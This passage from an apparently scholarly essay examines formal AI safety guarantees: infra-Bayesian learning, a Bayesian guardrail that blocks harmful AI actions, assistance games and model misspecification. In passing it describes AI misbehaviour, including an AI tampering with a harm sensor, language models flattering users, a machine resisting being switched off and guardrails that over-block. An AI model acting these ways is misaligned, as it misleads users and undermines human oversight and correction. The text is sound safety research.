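This experiment is a fair test of a bad prior, but not of a hypothesis class that omits the true environment. The badly calibrated Bayesian gave the risky world a probability of 1%, so its prior contained a grain of truth, and the Bayesian with the right prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian. The designers had also put the risky world in the infra-Bayesian agent's credal set. A test of misspecification would need a trap that neither kind of agent could represent.

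In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. A regret of 39.6 corresponds to pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the better arm, so it got no evidence that the arm was safe. On these figures, avoiding the better arm is worthwhile on average only if the probability of a risky world is above 4%, and the agent does not estimate that probability.

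In another experiment, a possibly hostile process sets the chances of reward anew in each round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it at least a 0.4 chance of reward. A Bayesian whose prior favours the first arm risks a chance of only 0.3. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, and that their agent would never switch to the first arm, however well that arm had done so far. Never switching is sensible if an opponent might be setting a trap. But if there is no trap and the chances stay at 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, the agent gives up a 0.3 chance of reward in every round.

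### How much realizability remains

Appel and Kosoy say that their framework makes the realizability assumption "much weaker and more realistic", but they still need it, because their theorems cover only environments consistent with some model in the class. Whether this is a real improvement depends on how hard it is to find a partial hypothesis that is both true and useful.

When the coin landed heads 40% of the time, a Bayesian who considered only 20% and 60% became certain of 60% and lost an average of 0.2 per bet. Suppose that an infra-Bayesian instead has ten hypotheses, each a band of probabilities ten percentage points wide. The bands cover every possible bias, so at least one of them is true. For this coin, the band from 30% to 40% is true, and it guarantees an average gain of 0.2 per bet on tails. Appel and Kosoy handle infinite classes of models in the same way, by picking a finite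 number of models and widening each one until together they cover all the rest.

A true band can still give a weak guarantee. If the coin landed heads 42% of the time, the only true band would be the one from 40% to 50%, which guarantees no gain at even odds, although a bet on tails would gain 0.16 on average. The bands are no use for the coin whose runs of heads and tails double in length. The earlier flips of that coin determine the next one, so the probability of heads is always either 0 or 1. A true hypothesis has to hold in every round, and only the band from 0 to 100% does. Laplace's rule still gets about two flips in three right, even though it is based on a false model.

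The hypothesis that anything can happen is true of every world, so a designer who includes it can always claim realizability. But it guarantees only the worst possible reward, and the difficulty is finding hypotheses that guarantee more. A hypothesis can show that a plan works in the worst case only if it rules out everything that could ruin the plan. Critics of infra-Bayesianism therefore suspect that any hypothesis strong enough to be useful in the real world would need an infeasible amount of detail, just as Bayesian hypotheses do.

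The traffic example supports this worry. The city's hypotheses leave open how traffic splits between the beach and the cinema, but under all of them the expected total never changes. If a new housing estate raises that total, they are all false. The designer could allow the total to lie anywhere in a range, but that replaces an equation with inequalities, which Kosoy's square-root bound doesn't cover. Appel and Kosoy's later framework allows inequalities, but the families that Kosoy proved hard to learn are still hard to learn in it.

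When every hypothesis is false, the theorems no longer apply. Kosoy's algorithm may still have one advantage over Bayes' rule, under which some hypothesis always looks good. Her algorithm discards hypotheses that fit the data badly, so it could end up with none. That would at least be a warning, although the algorithm doesn't specify what to do next.

Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but does not remove it. This still matters for an embedded agent, which can contain a true statement about part of its world even though it can't contain an exact model of the whole. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan (2022) interviews Kosoy about a later extension of the theory, meant to help with induction by agents that are part of the physical world. Critics worry that there may not be enough true statements of reasonable length. No theorem settles this, and the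 experiments so far are too small to be much evidence either way.

### Caution, computation and human values

The prior over hypotheses can help an infra-Bayesian agent choose between plans even when almost anything could go wrong with all of them. Suppose the agent gives 90% of its weight to the hypothesis that anything can happen, and 10% to the hypothesis that a certain bridge is safe. The first hypothesis gives every plan the same worst case, so it does not affect the choice, and the agent crosses the bridge because of the second. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore be less cautious than its worst-case reasoning suggests, depending on how the designer divides uncertainty between the prior and the credal sets. In the trap experiment, moving the uncertainty between safe and risky worlds from the prior to the credal sets raised the median regret in mostly safe worlds from 0.4 to 39.6.

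Computation is a more practical obstacle. Kosoy's thesis leaves open whether efficient algorithms exist. Appel and Kosoy say that their reinforcement learning algorithm isn't efficient, and they don't know whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a similar bound. Storing only the corners of a set works for two arms, but the number of corners can grow quickly. A belief with its own range for each of 20 separate probabilities has 2²⁰ corners, or more than a million. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting states, and they leave larger hypothesis classes and neural networks to future work.

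The main limitation for assistance games is that all these results assume a known reward function. The agent may be ignorant about the world, but it can always calculate how good an outcome was. Rob can't do that without knowing what Alice wants. One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a household robot that models objects with fixed probabilities and people with sets of distributions. This addresses how people will behave around the robot, which is a different problem from learning what they want it to do.

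A designer could treat uncertainty about Alice's values as Knightian too. Suppose Rob's credal set allows any value between 20 and 60 for the hotel booking, and Alice answers wrongly 10% of the time. Booking without asking is worth at least 20, while asking is worth at least 0.9 × 20 = 18, so Rob books without asking. If the true value is −30, Alice loses 30, as she did when Rob was a Bayesian with the same range.

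Widening the range to between −40 and 60 prevents this loss, but Rob then neither books nor asks, even if Alice would love the hotel. Doing nothing is worth 0, whereas booking could now be worth −40. Asking could be worth −4 on average, because Alice might wrongly approve a terrible hotel one time in ten.

Credal sets don't solve the identifiability problem either. Rob couldn't tell whether Alice preferred the cheaper hotel or systematically picked what she liked least. If he kept both explanations in one credal set, either hotel might be the one she dislikes, so his safest choice would be to book neither. To help her, he still needs a true assumption about how her choices relate to her preferences.

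## Whether tractable formalisms set aside the hardest part of alignment

Critics of formal safety research often object to the whole approach rather than to a particular theorem. Written out as an argument, their charge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The clean theorems need a correct model.
2. Correctness fails in the cases where safety matters most.
3. The guarantees do not weaken gradually as the error in the model grows.
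4. So the theorems leave the hardest part of alignment untouched.

The researchers who prove the theorems mostly accept the first premise, and some of them, such as Hutter, state it in their papers. Carey's case for an independent shutdown module relies on the second premise, and Demski and Garrabrant's argument about embedded agents supports it more generally. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a draft blog post, states the third premise most bluntly, claiming that a harm bound from Yoshua Bengio's group has "no graceful degradation" if its model is wrong. Yudkowsky comes closest to the conclusion in his exchange with Russell.

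### A bound on harm that needs the true theory

The bound does not concern reward learning, but it depends on the same assumption. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI proposes and blocks those that are too likely to cause harm. The guardrail has a finite or countable list of theories about the world, each of which assigns a probability to the data so far and to harm from the proposed action. The paper assumes that the list contains the true theory, though nobody knows which one it is.

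Bengio and colleagues compare the list to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. A majority vote could overrule that member. Always deferring to the most worried member would be safe but might block almost everything. Their guardrail therefore defers to the most worried member who is still plausible. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and shortlists each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Let P(i*) be the prior weight of the true theory. If α < δ · P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

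P(harm | true theory) ≤ max P(harm | theory i),

where the maximum runs over the shortlist.

The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight. When the data come from the true theory, this reciprocal never rises on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the true theory's weight never falls below δ · P(i*). This bound is more than α, so the true theory stays on the shortlist, and the highest estimate on the shortlist is at least as high as the true one.

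The shortlist also helps with an identifiability problem. Suppose one theory predicts harm, while another predicts only whether a sensor records harm. Both fit the data equally well as long as the sensor works, so a small enough α keeps both on the shortlist until then. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the tampering before it happens.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a ten-armed bandit that explodes if a reward is too high. A hidden string of ten bits determines the average rewards, giving 1,024 theories with equal prior weight. A 95% guarantee therefore needs an α below about 0.00005. Before any data arrive, every theory counts as plausible, and the guardrail blocks an action if even one theory predicts too much risk. In the experiments, guardrails with a very low α blocked nearly everything, so explosions were rare but the agents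 earned little reward. With a moderate α, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the posterior. Even a guardrail given the true theory failed often when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk make an explosion 93% likely.

The hidden string was always one of the 1,024, so the experiments didn't test a guardrail whose list is missing the truth.

### When the true theory isn't on the list

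If the true theory has no prior weight, no positive α meets the condition, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If every theory on the list treats an action as harmless, the highest estimate of harm is zero, and the guardrail allows the action however dangerous it is.

Bengio and colleagues note that, for data drawn independently from one distribution, the theory nearest the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence can replace the true theory in the convergence result. This helps little with rare dangers. Suppose a situation comes up once in a million observations and leads to harm half the time, but some theory puts the chance of harm at 0.1%. The mistake adds about 2.8 nats to that theory's divergence each time the situation occurs, or 0.0000028 nats per observation on average. If a rival theory gets the danger right but predicts everyday events worse by more than that tiny amount, it is further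 from the truth, and the learner favors the theory that underestimates the danger. I think this is the best argument for the second premise, because a learner corrects errors that show up often, and most disasters are rare.

Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* suggests a weaker benchmark, in which the prior includes a correct hypothesis or at least the best one a human could conceive by combining pieces of existing theories. This is easier to achieve, but a bound relative to the best human theory doesn't cover a danger that no human theory predicts. The 2024 paper also lists, as an open problem, bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. Infra-Bayesianism weakens realizability in a similar way.

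Bengio's group has since made the guardrail part of a larger plan to build Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using such a system to judge the actions of other AIs, and warns that its conditional estimates become undefined for scenarios to which it gives practically no probability. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) work out the plan in much more detail. They keep the assumption that the class includes at least one correct causal model, and they give every model in it a positive prior weight. They defend this by citing the generality of the class, whose models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length.

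*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* calls the 2024 version of the assumption circular. Checking that the class contains the truth would require checking that the system's model of the world is good enough, which the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. A very general class largely answers this objection, because nobody has to know which member is true, but it makes the 2024 bound much less useful. Under a simplicity prior, a true theory 1,000 bits long has a weight of about 2^(−1000), so the shortlist must include theories with almost no support. Some of these will predict harm from good actions, and how to limit this overcaution is another of the paper's open problems.

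### Whether small errors do small damage

The coin that landed heads 40% of the time shows how a slight difference in the true rate can turn a learner's gains into losses. The learner considered only rates of 20% and 60%. If the true rate is just under 38.7%, it settles on 20%, bets on tails and gains about 0.23 per bet. Just above that rate, it settles on 60% and loses about the same amount by betting on heads.

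In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have sudden transitions of this kind. They adapt the theory behind Berk–Nash equilibrium to models trained on human approval. A model that can't tell approval from accuracy flatters its users, and their approval then supports its belief that flattery is right. Depending on the rewards, flattery is either stable or part of a cycle. From experiments on six families of models, Xu and colleagues conclude that safety is "a discrete phase" and doesn't improve continuously with the size of the reward. But some of this abruptness comes from the set-up, because any agent that picks the best of a few actions will switch suddenly when their ranking changes.

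Other guarantees do weaken gradually. In Nayebi's theorem for corrigible agents, the probability P of a failure to defer satisfies

P · Δ₁ ≤ ε_ctrl + 4ε_model,

where Δ₁ is the safety margin, ε_ctrl is the error in planning and ε_model is the largest error in the learned utilities. With a margin of 10 and perfect planning, a model error of 0.1 allows failures at most 4% of the time, and half that error allows at most 2%.

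Contrary to the blog post, even the bound on harm has a version that weakens gradually. Suppose the list omits the truth but includes a near miss, and the near miss's forecasts fall short of the truth's by d nats per observation on average. By a standard inequality, the two theories' probabilities for any event in the first T observations differ by at most √(Td/2). If α is below δ times the near miss's prior weight, the near miss stays on the shortlist for those T observations with probability at least 1 − δ − √(Td/2). While it is on the shortlist, the guardrail underestimates harm by no more than the near miss does. With d = 0.0001, the extra risk of losing the near miss is at most 10% after 200 observations, but the formula no longer guarantees anything after 20,000.

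More data can make the problem worse in ordinary statistics too. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tests a 95% lower bound on the probability that every component of a system succeeds. When the model was correct, the bound held in 94% to 96% of simulated runs at every sample size. When the model was wrong, the bound held less often as the sample grew, because the estimates clustered more tightly around the wrong value.

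The direction of an error can matter more than its size. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that an agent with a wrong model stays safe as long as the worst outcome the model predicts is at least as bad as what really happens, though the agent then uses only part of the region that is truly safe. Someone still has to show that the model is pessimistic everywhere it matters. Pessimism about values can also keep an agent from acting or asking. When the range of possible values for the hotel was wide enough, Rob neither booked it nor asked Alice.

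The third premise is therefore too strong as a general claim. Guarantees tend to weaken gradually if the error is small in every situation, as Nayebi's theorem requires, but they can fail suddenly if the error is small only on average, or if small errors let a machine infer huge rewards that nearly cancel, as in Skalse and Abate's examples. Training on typical data mainly reduces the average error, so the premise is more plausible for real systems than for the theorems in general.

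### Which idealizations can be removed

Physicists routinely use false models, so a false assumption isn't a fault in itself. In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin described how Galileo left out friction and air resistance to make motion easier to analyse, and how later work could add such factors back. Michael Weisberg (2007) contrasts this *Galilean idealization* with *minimalist idealization*, which keeps only the most important causes, with no plan to add the rest. Some results depend on the idealization itself. In statistical physics, for example, a perfectly sharp boiling point exists only for an infinite number of particles. For the safety theorems, the useful test is whether a designer can remove the false assumption step by step, with the conclusion changing only slightly each time.

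The human model comes closest to passing this test. In the off-switch game, replacing a perfectly rational Alice with one who makes more and more mistakes smoothly reduces Rob's incentive to ask her from about 7.2 to zero. Hong and colleagues' experiments also suggest that results worsen gradually as the human model becomes less accurate, though Skalse and Abate's theorems show that this can fail when the machine considers a very rich set of rewards. A designer can improve the human model but will always need one, because choices alone don't reveal preferences.

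The reward class mostly fails the test. Rob has a reason to defer only if some reward function in his class makes the booking bad for Alice. A designer could gradually widen Rob's range of values, but only because everyone knows which quantity is uncertain. If the class is missing a feature, the designer doesn't know what to add, and adding other features may not narrow the gap. Carey's sign error also shows that a machine can have all the right features and still be wrong in a way that orders can't correct.

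The causal graph is a mixed case, because it is easy to correct one arrow at a time but doesn't by itself show which corrections matter. A single missing arrow can overturn the conclusion that a system has no incentive to change people's opinions, even if the arrow is too weak to change what the system does. Suppose the recommender's predictor gives weight w to clicks from users whom political posts have already made partisan, and weight 1 − w to clicks from moderates. Political posts then score 0.4 + 0.4w, while apolitical posts shown to users who stay moderate score 0.5. The graph has a path through opinions whenever w is above zero, but the system only starts showing political posts when w passes 0.25.

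### Assistance games as a statement of the goal

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has worked on assistance games, defends a more modest role for them. He compares them to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's informal description of what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. He calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want". They precisely describe a good outcome, but not how to build a machine that reaches it. Shah says it is obvious that nobody knows how to specify the reward class and the human model correctly, so he doesn't consider assistance games a solution to alignment.

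If he is right, the charge's conclusion is true but is a weak criticism, since a precise goal is useful even to people who can't reach it yet. The charge still applies to stronger descriptions, such as "provably beneficial" in Russell's slides.

Shah worries that assistance games have narrow safety margins. A slightly wrong human model might lead to a slightly wrong reward function, which might be enough for a catastrophe. He isn't sure, because the evidence that people don't want to be murdered is so plentiful that a machine would have to go badly wrong to miss it. If narrow margins were the only objection, he would still want a large part of the field to work on assistance games while others looked for something with wider margins.

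Another researcher replied that the margins are narrower still because the machine won't let people switch it off. The researcher also questioned what a machine could learn from people's actions alone. To find out how somebody ranks a humane utopia against a horrible future, the machine would have to work out how their everyday actions make each one more or less likely. The Boltzmann model is a poor guide here because it predicts that people will favor actions with very good outcomes, such as writing a short program that brings about utopia, and nobody does this. Shah agreed about the Boltzmann model but expected any realistic system to learn from what people say as well. People can simply say that the horrible future is bad, though the machine would still need a model of when to believe them.

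In a discussion of the research agenda at CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, Shah gave a more general defence: "All models are wrong; some are useful." He expects some misspecification in any system, and wants to know exactly how the system will misbehave before he worries about it. This is a reasonable demand, and Carey's games and the work on inverse reinforcement learning partly meet it.

The person Shah was answering, who had written a summary of the agenda, pointed out that assistance games use a model of agents twice, since researchers use it to understand the machine and the machine uses it to understand people. Researchers can revise their model when it stops working, but the machine can revise its model only if somebody has designed an algorithm for doing so. A physicist whose prediction fails can add friction to the model, whereas a Bayesian machine can only shift probability among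 the hypotheses it already has, so the comparison with physics doesn't hold for the machine's model. Shah accepts part of this, saying that if the plan were literally to run the optimal strategies of an assistance game, critics would be right to object that it assumes people's reward functions never change.

### Networks without an explicit prior

Shah gives a different reason for not working on assistance games. He expects advanced AI to come from scaled-up deep learning, where designers don't write the part that reasons. Instead, training searches an enormous number of possible programs for one that scores well. The theorems about assistance games apply only if that program keeps several hypotheses about what people want and narrows them down by watching people. But training constrains only what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs behave the same way on those inputs,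 and only some of them reason as the theorems require.

Infra-Bayesianism has the same problem. A trained network has no list of credal sets, so a designer can't check whether one of them is true. Part of the objection doesn't apply to causal incentive analysis. Its predictions of behaviour depend on how the network reasons, but its conclusions about what can affect the network's reward don't.

In a 2025 discussion, one critic argued that any version of infra-Bayesianism able to compete with language models would end up as a change to the models' training or surrounding software, designed to make them generalise more cautiously, and that few of the theorems would carry over. Vanessa Kosoy replied that she doesn't consider a safer language-model agent a viable route to aligned AI. She wants a theory of agents first, comparable to the theories of information and computational complexity, so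 that researchers can tell which approaches are promising. She thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained, and her answer is much weaker if there is less time. Another participant hoped for networks that learn an explicit model of the world and plan with it, which might be easier to inspect.

The Minecraft assistant in *AssistanceZero* already combines the two approaches in a small way, using a neural network and explicit search. This was possible because its designers could write down what counts as a goal in a building game.

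Xu and colleagues apply the theory of misspecification directly to language models, treating a network's inductive bias and the limits on what it can represent as its hypothesis class. But their main theorem about long-run behaviour assumes a Bayesian learner whose actions become optimal given its beliefs. Experiments in which networks behave as the theory predicts are some evidence that this description fits, but they don't show that the networks contain a hypothesis class.

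The 2026 paper on Scientist AI takes another approach, with a theorem about the training process. It calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. The theorem states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and C limits how much training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. They argue that R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors made each mistake and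 the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

The theorem doesn't assume independence. In the example, if a single false belief about what is harmless caused all 10,000 mistakes, the share could be close to 1%. In practice nobody can calculate C or R directly, and tests alone couldn't certify that R is small, though they could show that it is large.

The theorem applies to networks because it doesn't require the predictor to be an exact Bayesian. But it measures harm by the ideal Bayesian posterior, not by the truth. If that posterior gives a hazard too little probability, a network that matches it perfectly still counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't establish whether the posterior gives enough probability to the hazards that matter.
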